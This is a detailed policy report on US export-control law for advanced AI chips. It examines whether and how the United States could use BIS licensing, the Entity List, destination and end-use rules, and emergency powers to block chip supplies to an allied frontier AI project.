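# US export controls on AI chips and models, and how they could be used against a foreign frontier AI project

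## What a foreign frontier project would need, and why its chips could be withheld

The United States controls exports of the chips used to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Since October 2022 it has aimed these controls mainly at China. In June 2026 it briefly applied the same body of law to two AI models from the American developer Anthropic, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department rewrote its chip rules again. Countries that buy their AI from American firms, including close allies, have begun to ask whether they should build their own. If some of them tried, the United States might be able to stop them by withholding the chips. How easily it could do so depends on the law, who makes the chips and who else wants them.

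### Why frontier models take so many chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. Nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China. According to an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited in *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the two countries hold about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and account for all fifty of the top-ranked models.

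A model of this kind consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. The developer feeds the model text, compares its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess, repeating this over trillions of words. The arithmetic is simple, but there is an enormous amount of it. In 2025, US rule-makers used 10^26 operations as the threshold for the largest models. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years. This is why developers buy chips by the hundred thousand. That many chips, perfectly synchronized, would need twelve days, but real clusters fall well short of this, so real runs take much longer.

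According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the standard cluster for frontier development in 2026 has 100,000 chips. It costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. They report that the cost of a final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, and that single large runs should cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. For this reason, Anton Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* (2026) that the few million dollars often quoted for Chinese models such as DeepSeek R1 are misleading. A developer also needs chips for the experiments used to design the final run, and for the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful system. It needs still more chips to run its own AI coding agents, which now do much of a laboratory's routine work.

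Better methods can partly offset a shortage of chips. They halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so a determined state can, as Woodward and Rogoyski put it, always build last year's model. Withholding chips would therefore not stop a country from having AI, but it could keep the country behind the frontier, because the leaders benefit from the same methods and have far more chips.

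### How an export control works

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before shipping certain goods to certain places or people. The government may grant the licence, attach conditions to it or refuse it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs this system for civilian goods with possible military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations. Because the duty falls first on the seller, the US government can stop a French purchase without having authority over the French buyer, as long as it has authority over the company that sells.

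The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. If Nvidia sends servers from Texas to Marseille, that is an export. If the French owner later ships them to Montreal, that is a reexport, a movement from one foreign country to another. If the servers stay in France but pass to a different company, or the owner puts them to a different use, BIS calls it an in-country transfer. The definition of an export also covers the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats this "deemed export" as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

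Reexports and transfers can need licences because American jurisdiction over goods continues after they leave the country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover every item inside the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign products that contain controlled American parts. Coverage alone does not create a licence requirement, and in an earlier edition the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) warned against confusing the two. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will have it and what they will do with it.

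For AI chips BIS applies all four tests:

- **Item.** BIS gives controlled goods a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090.
- **Destination.** Chips need a licence if they are bound for countries on three BIS lists, which include China. Since 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the same holds for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies that have a US headquarters. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved entities.
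- **User.** A seller needs a licence to supply the subsidiary of a Chinese company wherever in the world the subsidiary operates. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).
- **Use.** Since November a seller also needs a licence for chips that it knows will go into a data centre, in any country, that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies over a network.

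Chips for a data centre in France, Canada or Australia with local owners and users meet the item test but none of the others. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also removed a worldwide licence requirement, dating from January 2025, that it had never enforced. As the rules stand, Nvidia could ship chips to an allied frontier project without a licence, and stopping the shipment would take a new decision in Washington. The text of the rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), provides one way to do this. It lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the list that begins with Indonesia, after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS justified that list by the risk that chips sold in those countries might be diverted to forbidden users, which is a different concern from an ally building a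 rival to Claude.

A licence requirement is also only as strict as the policy for judging applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives them strong reason to approve it, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but kept the licence requirement.

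### The project Leicht describes

Leicht, an AI policy writer with colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, published *The Moonshot* within days of the June order against Anthropic's models. He had long argued against projects of this kind, and he says readers can take the essay as a plan or as a demonstration that nobody will ever carry it out. Either way, the essay is useful because it gives figures for a kind of project that governments mostly discuss without them.

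The likely founding members are the European Union, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have a standing invitation, though Leicht doubts that they would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees. The project would run like a private company and absorb teams from existing firms such as France's Mistral. Governments would provide most of the money, because he thinks the members' combined venture markets could not fund the project. He puts the total at about $500 billion over four years, which roughly matches the sum of his separate estimates.

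| Item | Leicht's estimate, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Rented computing power and reuse of public supercomputers | 25 |
| Energy and grid | 13 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |
| Payments and subsidies to keep voters and host regions on side | 80 |
| Sum | 486–511 |

Leicht bases his figure for chips and data centres on the assumption that the project needs about as much computing power as one major American laboratory has scheduled, with less of it for serving customers and perhaps more for research. He estimates that this would take at least 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. These numbers are guesses, and he says that he is no expert on semiconductors or data centres and that they "might be off by a lot", but he trusts the order of magnitude.

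Woodward and Rogoyski's cluster figures provide a rough check on Leicht's estimates. At 130 to 180 megawatts per 100,000 chips, 3 million chips would draw 3.9 to 5.4 gigawatts, a little under Leicht's range. The costs agree less well. Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of nearly $40 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre implies $200 to 240 billion for a project of this size, while their price for a 100,000-chip cluster implies only $90 to 150 billion. These two figures are inconsistent, even though both rely on the same consultancy. Leicht's cost estimate is higher than either, partly because he adds a premium for inexperienced builders in a crowded market. Together, these sources support an estimate no more precise than a few million chips and a few hundred billion dollars.

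Even so, the scale is far beyond what his coalition has. The EU's original plan for four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 processors each would supply at most a sixth of the chips needed. The closest project in size is the five-gigawatt campus planned in the United Arab Emirates, and the Emiratis accepted American export conditions to get it.

### Building or importing

Some countries wanted home-grown AI before the June order. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), first published in February, argued for "sovereign AI" strategies, meaning national influence over how a country develops and deploys the technology. One concern is data. Chatham House notes that the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel US companies to hand over data they store abroad. Canada announced its plan for a "sovereign AI foundation" on 4 June (Wang, *EU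 tech sovereignty may be illusion*), eight days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic.

The argument became more pointed after the letter, when businesses in allied countries lost models that they had built into their daily work. The French president warned that European governments could not build on systems that someone else might switch off overnight. If frontier AI matters for defence and growth, and a foreign government can withdraw it within days, then depending on it is a security problem. Woodward and Rogoyski draw a parallel with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and that was enough for Europe to build Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The motive for a foreign AI project is similar, but the cost is much higher. Galileo and its Russian and Chinese counterparts together cost tens of billions of dollars, while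 Leicht's project alone would cost about $500 billion, and its owners would have to keep reinvesting to stay at the frontier.

Price is one reason many analysts, including Leicht, would rather see these countries import. *Import Imperatives*, a companion essay by Leicht that treats a cut-off as a remote possibility, argues that middle powers (states with real weight but no frontier developer) are outmatched in capital, energy, chips and talent, and lack the revenue to renew all four. American capacity also keeps growing, and the most ambitious schemes outside the United States and China aim for what America had a year earlier. It can take years to become clear that a national champion is failing, and in the meantime the government may push domestic firms towards the champion's worse product to keep it alive.

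He ranks the risks of importing and suggests a response to each. He says a country should stay free to switch suppliers in case one raises its prices. A supplier may also ration access when computing power is short, so he advises spreading contracts across several providers and locations. He recommends secure domestic data centres for the most sensitive work and a second-tier developer among close allies as a fallback, but these would only partly address an outright cut-off.

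In *The Moonshot*, Leicht still thinks importing is the better course under current conditions. But if frontier systems become decisive and American supply becomes unreliable, he thinks only a full-scale project will do. He sees little use in a cheaper "fast follower" that trails the leaders by some months, because it could no longer see what to copy if Washington cut off access to frontier systems, and buying access would cost far less than following if Washington did not.

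States without a frontier developer seem to have another option, which is to use open or licensed models. In July 2026, British and American government testers set AI models a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download, reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It is clearly behind, but clearly worth having if the alternative is no model at all. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise these states to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on running such models on machines they control. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also advises against trying to match the superpowers, and recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on AI for industry and critical infrastructure.

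Less ambitious projects also need American chips. Noetra, a Japanese effort to build models for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings points out that this exposes it to US jurisdiction. The power to withhold chips therefore matters to many more buyers than the one Leicht imagines.

### Three premises and a prediction

Leicht's view of that power takes up a single sentence. "Export controlling chips is very easy", he writes, and he gives three grounds:

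1. The legal authorities are already in place.
2. The supply chain runs entirely through an American firm, by which he means Nvidia.
3. There are enough American buyers for the chips that the project would not get.

Whether a refusal would work depends on legal authority and concentrated supply. If the US government lacked the authority, Nvidia could ignore the refusal or contest it in court, and if a second supplier were outside American reach, the coalition could buy from that supplier instead. Strong demand from other buyers would lower the cost of refusing. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, it loses little, at least for the moment, by turning away a coalition that wants 3 million. The other buyers need not be American, although Leicht words the point that way.

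Leicht also predicts that Washington would actually use this power. He reasons that an administration that has just restricted frontier models would hardly allow unlimited chip sales to a project whose declared purpose is to reproduce those models abroad. Brookings expects a similar reaction even to its own, much milder proposal, and lists licence conditions on advanced chips among Washington's possible responses. Neither forecast is evidence of what a government will do, and Leicht gives several reasons to doubt his own. Nvidia wants a wide pool of customers and has more influence with this administration than Anthropic does. Chips are not directly dangerous in the way that a model skilled at hacking is, so people would fear their sale only if they believed the project would succeed, and he suspects that many Americans won't. The administration has also hesitated to cut off China, partly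 for fear of driving Chinese industry to make better chips of its own. Leicht notes that Washington might therefore, oddly, sell chips to China while refusing them to its allies. He suggests that the coalition deter a refusal by threatening to withhold supplies that American chipmaking needs.

Leicht counts on American disbelief in the project, which would not last if the project went well. He thinks it might field a frontier model within two years of its launch, and he expects US intelligence agencies to press for a halt to chip sales once it begins to succeed. Because the purchases run over four years, a project that bought at an even pace would still need to buy about half its chips when Washington first had a reason to refuse them.

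## The legal powers to stop a chip shipment

Leicht's claim that the legal authorities are already in place is true of the statute but only partly true of the regulations. Congress has given the President enough power over exports to block a chip sale to France, but BIS has not yet written a rule that covers such a sale. A 2018 law mainly determines how fast BIS could write one and who could object.

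### What Congress authorised

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which became law in August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill, gives BIS most of its powers. Under section 4812 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the President "shall control" the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items under American jurisdiction, whoever ships them. No commercial arrangement, such as a signed purchase order or a joint venture, would protect a buyer.

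Under Section 4813 of the U.S. Code, the Commerce Secretary keeps a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons and end-uses that threaten the United States. The Secretary can require licences, attach conditions to them, revoke them, and notify a company individually that it needs one. The section also allows the Secretary to take any other necessary action that no law forbids.

ECRA gives much less power over people. The President can control what Americans do abroad only in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, a few kinds of industrial project, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. The list would not cover an American engineer at a civilian AI laboratory in Paris, unless the laboratory also worked for French intelligence.

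Congress also wrote a policy statement into section 4811, and much of it favours an allied buyer. Under it, the government should use export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as national security or foreign policy requires. It should prefer controls that other countries share, and limit unilateral controls on goods widely available abroad. Congress listed military cooperation with NATO members as one purpose of the system, but it also listed preserving American military superiority and leadership in technology. An official who wanted to refuse chips to a rival AI project would cite the last two purposes.

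Scarcity is a weaker reason. The earlier 1979 law let the President control exports for national security, foreign policy or short supply (Congressional Research Service, 2018). ECRA's policy statement keeps the first two grounds but drops short supply. Strong American demand might reduce Nvidia's losses from a refusal, as Leicht argues, but BIS could not simply give that demand as its reason. Section 4815 of the U.S. Code offers a partial substitute. It requires BIS to deny a licence if the export would significantly harm the defence industrial base, for instance by reducing the supply of an American-made item that the Pentagon is likely to buy. This provision would not help much with chips made in Taiwan.

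The policy statement has little force because section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts ECRA decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. That act normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, take comments and wait before the rule takes effect. It also lets an injured company ask a court to strike down a decision as arbitrary. Neither provision applies to BIS, except in some penalty proceedings. BIS often issues an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once, and takes comments afterwards. It released the November 2026 rule on a Monday and put it into force that Thursday. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

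Sellers have strong reasons to comply. Under the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2021), a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, so an illegal sale of $10 billion in chips could bring a $20 billion fine.

### Which chips the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies a chip as 3A090 if it does enough arithmetic per second, or if it does somewhat less but in a small area. The thresholds below come from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which tightened the original controls of October 2022. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) uses the same two measures to describe the classification after the November rule.

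BIS calls its measure of speed total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, which is most of what a chip does when it trains a model. MacTOPS is the number of these, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second. The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and the bit length is how many bits each number takes up. A chip usually runs about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its score is about the same at either length, and BIS uses the highest score.

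An H100 working on 8-bit numbers has a MacTOPS of about 990, so its TPP is 2 × 990 × 8, or roughly 15,800. This figure excludes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles many of the speeds Nvidia advertises. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced processes.

BIS then sorts data-centre chips into two groups:

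- **3A090.a:** TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **3A090.b**, which BIS treats more leniently: TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Without the density test, a manufacturer could sell many small chips, each scoring just under 4,800, and let the buyer link them together. Under the test, a chip scoring 4,799 falls outside both groups only if it covers at least about 3,000 square millimetres, more than three times the area of the largest single piece of silicon that standard equipment can print.

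| Nvidia chip | TPP | Area, mm² | Density | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below both groups |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | 3A090.a |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit under these limits, and its TPP is 32 points below the 3A090.b threshold. An allied project could in theory buy similar chips, but it would need about 15 of them to match the processing performance of one B200, or about 45 million instead of Leicht's 3 million.

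TPP also affects how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judges license applications. Under the January 2026 policy for China, BIS reviews applications case by case for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and meet the policy's other conditions. An H100 is below that threshold and a B200 is well above it.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and many go from Asia to the customer without entering the United States. BIS controls these chips through a foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to a foreign-made good because of the technology used to make it.

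In 2024 Congress put a rule of this kind for Iran into statute. It has a product test and a destination test. An item meets the product test if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it was made in a factory where a major piece of equipment is such a product. It meets the destination test if the seller knows that it will go to Iran or become part of certain goods destined for Iran.

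The rule for AI chips works similarly. Engineers design the chips with American software, and TSMC's factories use machines built with American technology. Either is enough to satisfy the product test, so to avoid the rule, TSMC would have to replace every major machine the rule covers, and its customers would have to replace their design software too.

The destination test used to exclude most allies, but the Biden administration's January 2025 rule extended US jurisdiction over advanced chips to the whole world (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). BIS kept that part when it rescinded most of the rest in November 2026 (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). The chip stays under US jurisdiction even inside a foreign-made server (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). So a chip that goes straight from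 Taiwan to France is already subject to BIS rules, even though nobody needs a licence to send it.

### Where an allied buyer stands today

Legal 500 counts about 45 countries for which a seller generally needs a licence whoever the buyer is, up from about 40 before the November rule. Most belong to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which BIS uses for national security concerns, missile concerns and arms embargoes. BIS leaves out some that also appear on its lists of closer partners. A&O Shearman and National Law Review set out the licensing policies, which for advanced chips come to this:

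| Destination | Licence needed? | How BIS judges applications |
|---|---|---|
| France, Canada, Australia | No | Not applicable |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller reports monthly | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless BIS has pre-approved the recipients | Presumption of approval |
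| Other countries in D:1 and D:4 | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Macau and the D:5 countries, including China | Yes | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review of some less powerful chips for China and Macau |

A company with its headquarters in France, Canada or Australia therefore needs no licence to receive Blackwell chips at home, and the location of its headquarters adds no restrictions elsewhere. But American companies still have an advantage. If Microsoft and a French project each built a data centre in Malaysia, Nvidia would need a licence to supply the French one but could supply Microsoft's by filing reports.

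If the project designed its own chips and paid TSMC to make them, it would not depend on Nvidia, but it would still depend on which countries the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) trusts. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories new procedures for checking such orders, and the November 2026 rule tightened them. A factory now needs a licence to ship certain 3A090.a chips anywhere unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorised". According to Holland & Knight, designers can qualify only if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or in two groups of mostly friendly countries. French, Canadian and Australian designers are therefore eligible, but Israeli ones are not.

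### A letter to the chip sellers

The quickest way to stop a shipment is an is-informed letter. BIS tells a company in writing that it needs a licence for certain exports, and the requirement applies from then on. Section 4813 of the U.S. Code provides for notice "either individually by specific notice or through amendment to any regulation". ECRA does not require BIS to publish the letter or to warn Congress, because BIS must give Congress advance notice only of changes to the regulations.

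BIS used this power on 26 August 2022, when it told Nvidia by letter that it immediately needed a licence to send its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. AMD received a similar letter about its most powerful chip. The public learned of this on 31 August, when Nvidia told investors that about $400 million of sales in that quarter were at risk. The government then allowed some exports that Nvidia needed to finish developing the H100. The letters had already held up shipments for six weeks when, on 7 October, BIS announced the general rule that *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China’s Ability to Purchase* describes.

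A letter can also cover chips that fall outside 3A090. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia expected to record charges of up to $5.5 billion as a result.

To stop an allied project, BIS would write to Nvidia and AMD, and probably to the largest server makers. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a distributor with chips already in stock could go on selling them. Those sales would do little for a project that needs 3 million new chips, because most of them would have to come from Nvidia. The letter would not stay secret for long. Nvidia's shareholders would want to know why the company had lost an order worth tens of billions of dollars, and the coalition would notice as soon as deliveries stopped.

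The larger doubt is whether BIS has a suitable legal basis. Its regulations tie individual notices to particular risks, such as the risk of military use in China and Russia in the 2022 letters. The November 2026 rule contains a new power of this kind, but National Law Review describes it as covering the risk that chips will end up in data centres that serve Chinese and other D:5 companies. Neither risk applies to a French laboratory with French customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises the new power more loosely, as a power to require licences for exports to certain persons or destinations, and a government lawyer would presumably prefer that reading.

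BIS could instead rely on the statute, which does not limit notices to particular dangers. But the statute refers to informing a company that a licence "is required", so Nvidia could argue that BIS may only announce a requirement that already exists, not create one. BIS would answer that the same section lets it require licences "as appropriate". Most sellers would probably stop shipping during the dispute, because they could be penalised if a licence turned out to be required.

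### The Entity List

BIS could also add the project itself to the Entity List. Sellers need a licence to supply specified goods to foreign organisations on the list, and BIS usually refuses it. BIS says the list covers parties involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or at significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments, and in some cases the Treasury, decides who is listed. It adds a name by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. The committee could therefore list a French project over the State Department's objection, and any single department could then block its removal.

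A listing takes longer than a letter, because several departments have to vote and BIS publishes the result. It also reaches more sellers, since everyone who deals in American-controlled goods has to check the list. BIS can also attach a foreign direct product rule to a listing, as it did in October 2023 when it listed two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, thirteen entities in all. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that chip factories then needed a licence before sending finished chips to those entities.

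BIS can also list firms from friendly countries. In November 2021 it added two Israeli companies, NSO Group and Candiru, to the Entity List for supplying spyware that foreign governments used against journalists, officials and activists. But selling spyware is quite different from training a general-purpose model, and putting a project owned by the French and Canadian governments on the same list as Huawei would be a considerable step.

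The project could try to buy through another company. *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), automatically extended listings to any firm at least half owned by listed entities. BIS (2025) then suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, when it will return unless BIS extends the suspension. Even in force, the rule would cover only companies that the project owned, so if the same governments set up a new company, BIS would have to find and list it separately.

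The project has a better argument under the statute. Congress told the Commerce Secretary to list foreign persons who are a threat under one paragraph of the policy statement. That paragraph covers weapons proliferation, terrorism, military programmes that could threaten the United States or its allies, and activities undertaken specifically to disrupt critical infrastructure. It does not mention commercial or technological rivalry. BIS might reply that a model good at hacking could disrupt infrastructure, but the project would hardly be training it "specifically" for that.

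### Adding a country to the licence list

The November 2026 rule lets the Commerce Secretary require licences for shipments to France as a whole by adding it to a list of countries. Five countries joined the list under the rule three days after BIS released the text, and shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive. Adding France would probably be about as quick once officials had agreed on it, though agreement can be slow. BIS said the rule was written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that agencies had disagreed about issuing it.

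Under this method, BIS imposes the requirement on the goods, by destination, and can cite foreign policy as its reason, so it does not depend on the statute's list of threatening persons and uses. BIS would have more trouble citing the risk of diversion again, as it did in November. National Law Review reports that BIS will judge applications for the five countries partly by how well each enforces export controls and works with BIS. France and Canada should do well on both.

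A country-wide requirement seems very blunt, since it would also apply to French banks, hospitals and universities that want chips for ordinary purposes. BIS could soften this by extending the exception for American companies to France. American cloud companies could then keep filling their French data centres while French companies waited for licences. Many French customers would probably end up renting from the American companies, which the US government might not mind.

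The coalition would respond by building somewhere else. The licence requirement depends on where the chips go, so if BIS added France but not Spain, a French-owned data centre in Spain could still get chips without a licence. To prevent this, BIS would have to add every country that might host the project. For the whole coalition, that means the European Union, Canada and Australia, and every buyer there would learn of the change on the same day.

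When a licence is required, BIS could also hold up a project for some time without refusing any applications. Section 4815 of the U.S. Code requires BIS to tell applicants why it refuses them. Congress also said BIS should generally answer within 30 days, but did not make that a binding deadline.

### A rule against frontier training

BIS could instead require a licence for a particular use of chips, wherever they go. For example, a seller might need one for any chip it knows will help train a model using more than 10^26 operations for a developer based outside the United States. This rule would not affect French hospitals, and the project could not avoid it by moving to Spain.

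BIS has already come close to this for China. In May 2025, according to Mondaq, it warned sellers about data centres that train models for Chinese companies, because the models might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. It also said that foreign companies doing such training could be added to the Entity List. The November 2026 control on data centres with Chinese customers is a full worldwide licence requirement of the same type, although it depends on who gets the computing power rather than what they train.

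Use-based controls normally depend on what the seller knows, and a seller cannot see what a customer runs on its chips. This matters less with a coalition that has announced a $500 billion plan to build a frontier model than it would with a secret project. BIS could also copy the November rule, under which it presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use if the data centre refuses to answer questions about its customers.

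The difficulty is partly political, because BIS would have to publish a rule whose plain purpose was to stop allies from building frontier AI. It would also have to word the rule so that it didn't cover, for example, a Korean company training a large model with US approval. And the project could make the same statutory objection that it could make to an Entity Listing, since Congress tied the list of threatening end-uses to the same paragraph on weapons, terrorism and infrastructure.

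BIS can use both methods, as it did in 2022, when it sent letters and published a rule six weeks later. Repeating that sequence would give it time to settle the rule's wording while the chips stayed in Taiwan.

### What a court could review

Because of the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, companies cannot use the arguments they usually make against regulators. Nvidia could not win by showing that BIS had ignored evidence or failed to weigh the cost to American business. It could still claim that BIS had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

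A Chinese textile company made the second claim in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). BIS had put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, and the company argued that the statute's paragraph on weapons and terrorism does not cover labour abuses. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company was unlikely to show the clear and extreme error that such a claim requires. An allied AI project would make much the same argument. It could add that Congress listed human rights among the purposes of export control, but not protecting American AI firms from competition. However, Congress did list technological leadership, and BIS could use the catch-all power for anything the paragraph leaves out.

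A challenger could also cite a sentence in the policy statement where Congress says the government may use its ECRA powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the statement. Read literally, that sentence would require every control to serve American competitiveness and cooperation with other governments as well as security. Few controls could meet that requirement, so a court would probably avoid reading it that way.

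It is also unclear who would sue. Nvidia has the strongest claim to be heard, but it needs licences from BIS for its other business, including sales to China. A foreign project would struggle to claim constitutional rights for its activities abroad. WilmerHale doubts that ECRA authorises all of the November rule, because BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations. That doubt would not help a buyer of physical chips, which the statute clearly covers.

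### What Congress could do

Before BIS changes its regulations, the administration must explain the change to one Senate committee and one House committee, but the law sets no minimum notice period and gives the committees no veto. Congress could cancel a published rule under the Congressional Review Act, since ECRA does not exempt BIS from it. The President could veto the cancellation, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. A letter to one company would probably not count as a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

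Congress could also rewrite ECRA, for instance by exempting treaty allies or requiring a vote before BIS restricts them. Recently, though, it has mostly favored more controls. The 2024 statute on Iran ordered the administration to apply them, and the proposed Remote Access Security Act would add to BIS's powers. WilmerHale says the bill has some bipartisan support but has not become law.

### Emergency and defence production powers

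ECRA leaves other export laws in force (section 4825 of the U.S. Code), and two of them could help a President who wanted to go further. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a President who declares an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad can block dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Presidents used IEEPA to keep the export regulations in force for most of the time between 2001, when the 1979 law lapsed, and the passage of ECRA.

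IEEPA could cover payments, cloud contracts and services that ECRA might not. A President would first have to declare an emergency about a close ally, or find an existing one that fits. President Trump did this in 2025, when he used an emergency over drug trafficking to impose tariffs on Canada, though the Supreme Court ruled the next year that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

The government would also lose some protection in court, because Commerce Department actions under IEEPA have no general exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act. In 2020 a federal judge blocked the department's attempt to remove TikTok from American app stores, partly because IEEPA exempts "informational materials". That exemption, which Congress carried over into ECRA, does not cover chips but might cover model weights.

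Under the Defense Production Act, the President can order a company to fill government orders for national defence before any others, and can direct how it allocates scarce goods. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act to require its approval for exports of certain masks and gloves. The mask maker 3M had already said publicly that the administration wanted it to stop supplying Canada, and the agency exempted shipments there after Canadian protests. Congress has to renew most of the act's powers every few years. While they are in force, the government could cite the shortage of chips as its reason for blocking exports, which it cannot do under ECRA.

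## Control over chips already delivered and over rented computing power

If the US began refusing to export chips halfway through Leicht's project, the coalition would already own about 1.5 million of them and could try to rent more from cloud companies. ECRA mainly governs the movement of goods, but in November 2026 BIS issued a rule on what foreign data centres may do with American chips after delivery, and for whom. The rule is aimed at Chinese customers and does not restrict allies. If BIS wrote a similar rule for an allied project, the project would probably keep the chips it owned but lose much of the computing power it rented.

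### Why BIS acted on renting

Chinese companies have been unable to buy the best American chips since October 2022, but they have been able to rent them in nearby countries. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that chips rented abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

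### How section 744.24 works

BIS responded with a new section of its regulations, 744.24. A seller now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places also count. The section also covers servers containing the chips, and related software and technology. BIS judges applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions.

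To apply the threshold, the data centre adds up the chips that these customers can use:

aggregate TPP = sum over chip types of (number of chips × TPP of one chip)

The National Law Review worked out how much hardware this means.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

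Only computing power rented to covered customers counts toward the limit. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and stay under the limit, at about 11.1 million. Even at perfect efficiency, 758 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit is far below what a frontier training run requires. WilmerHale calls it "notably low". A low limit makes some sense if customers might rent from several unrelated companies at once, because BIS does not add those amounts together.

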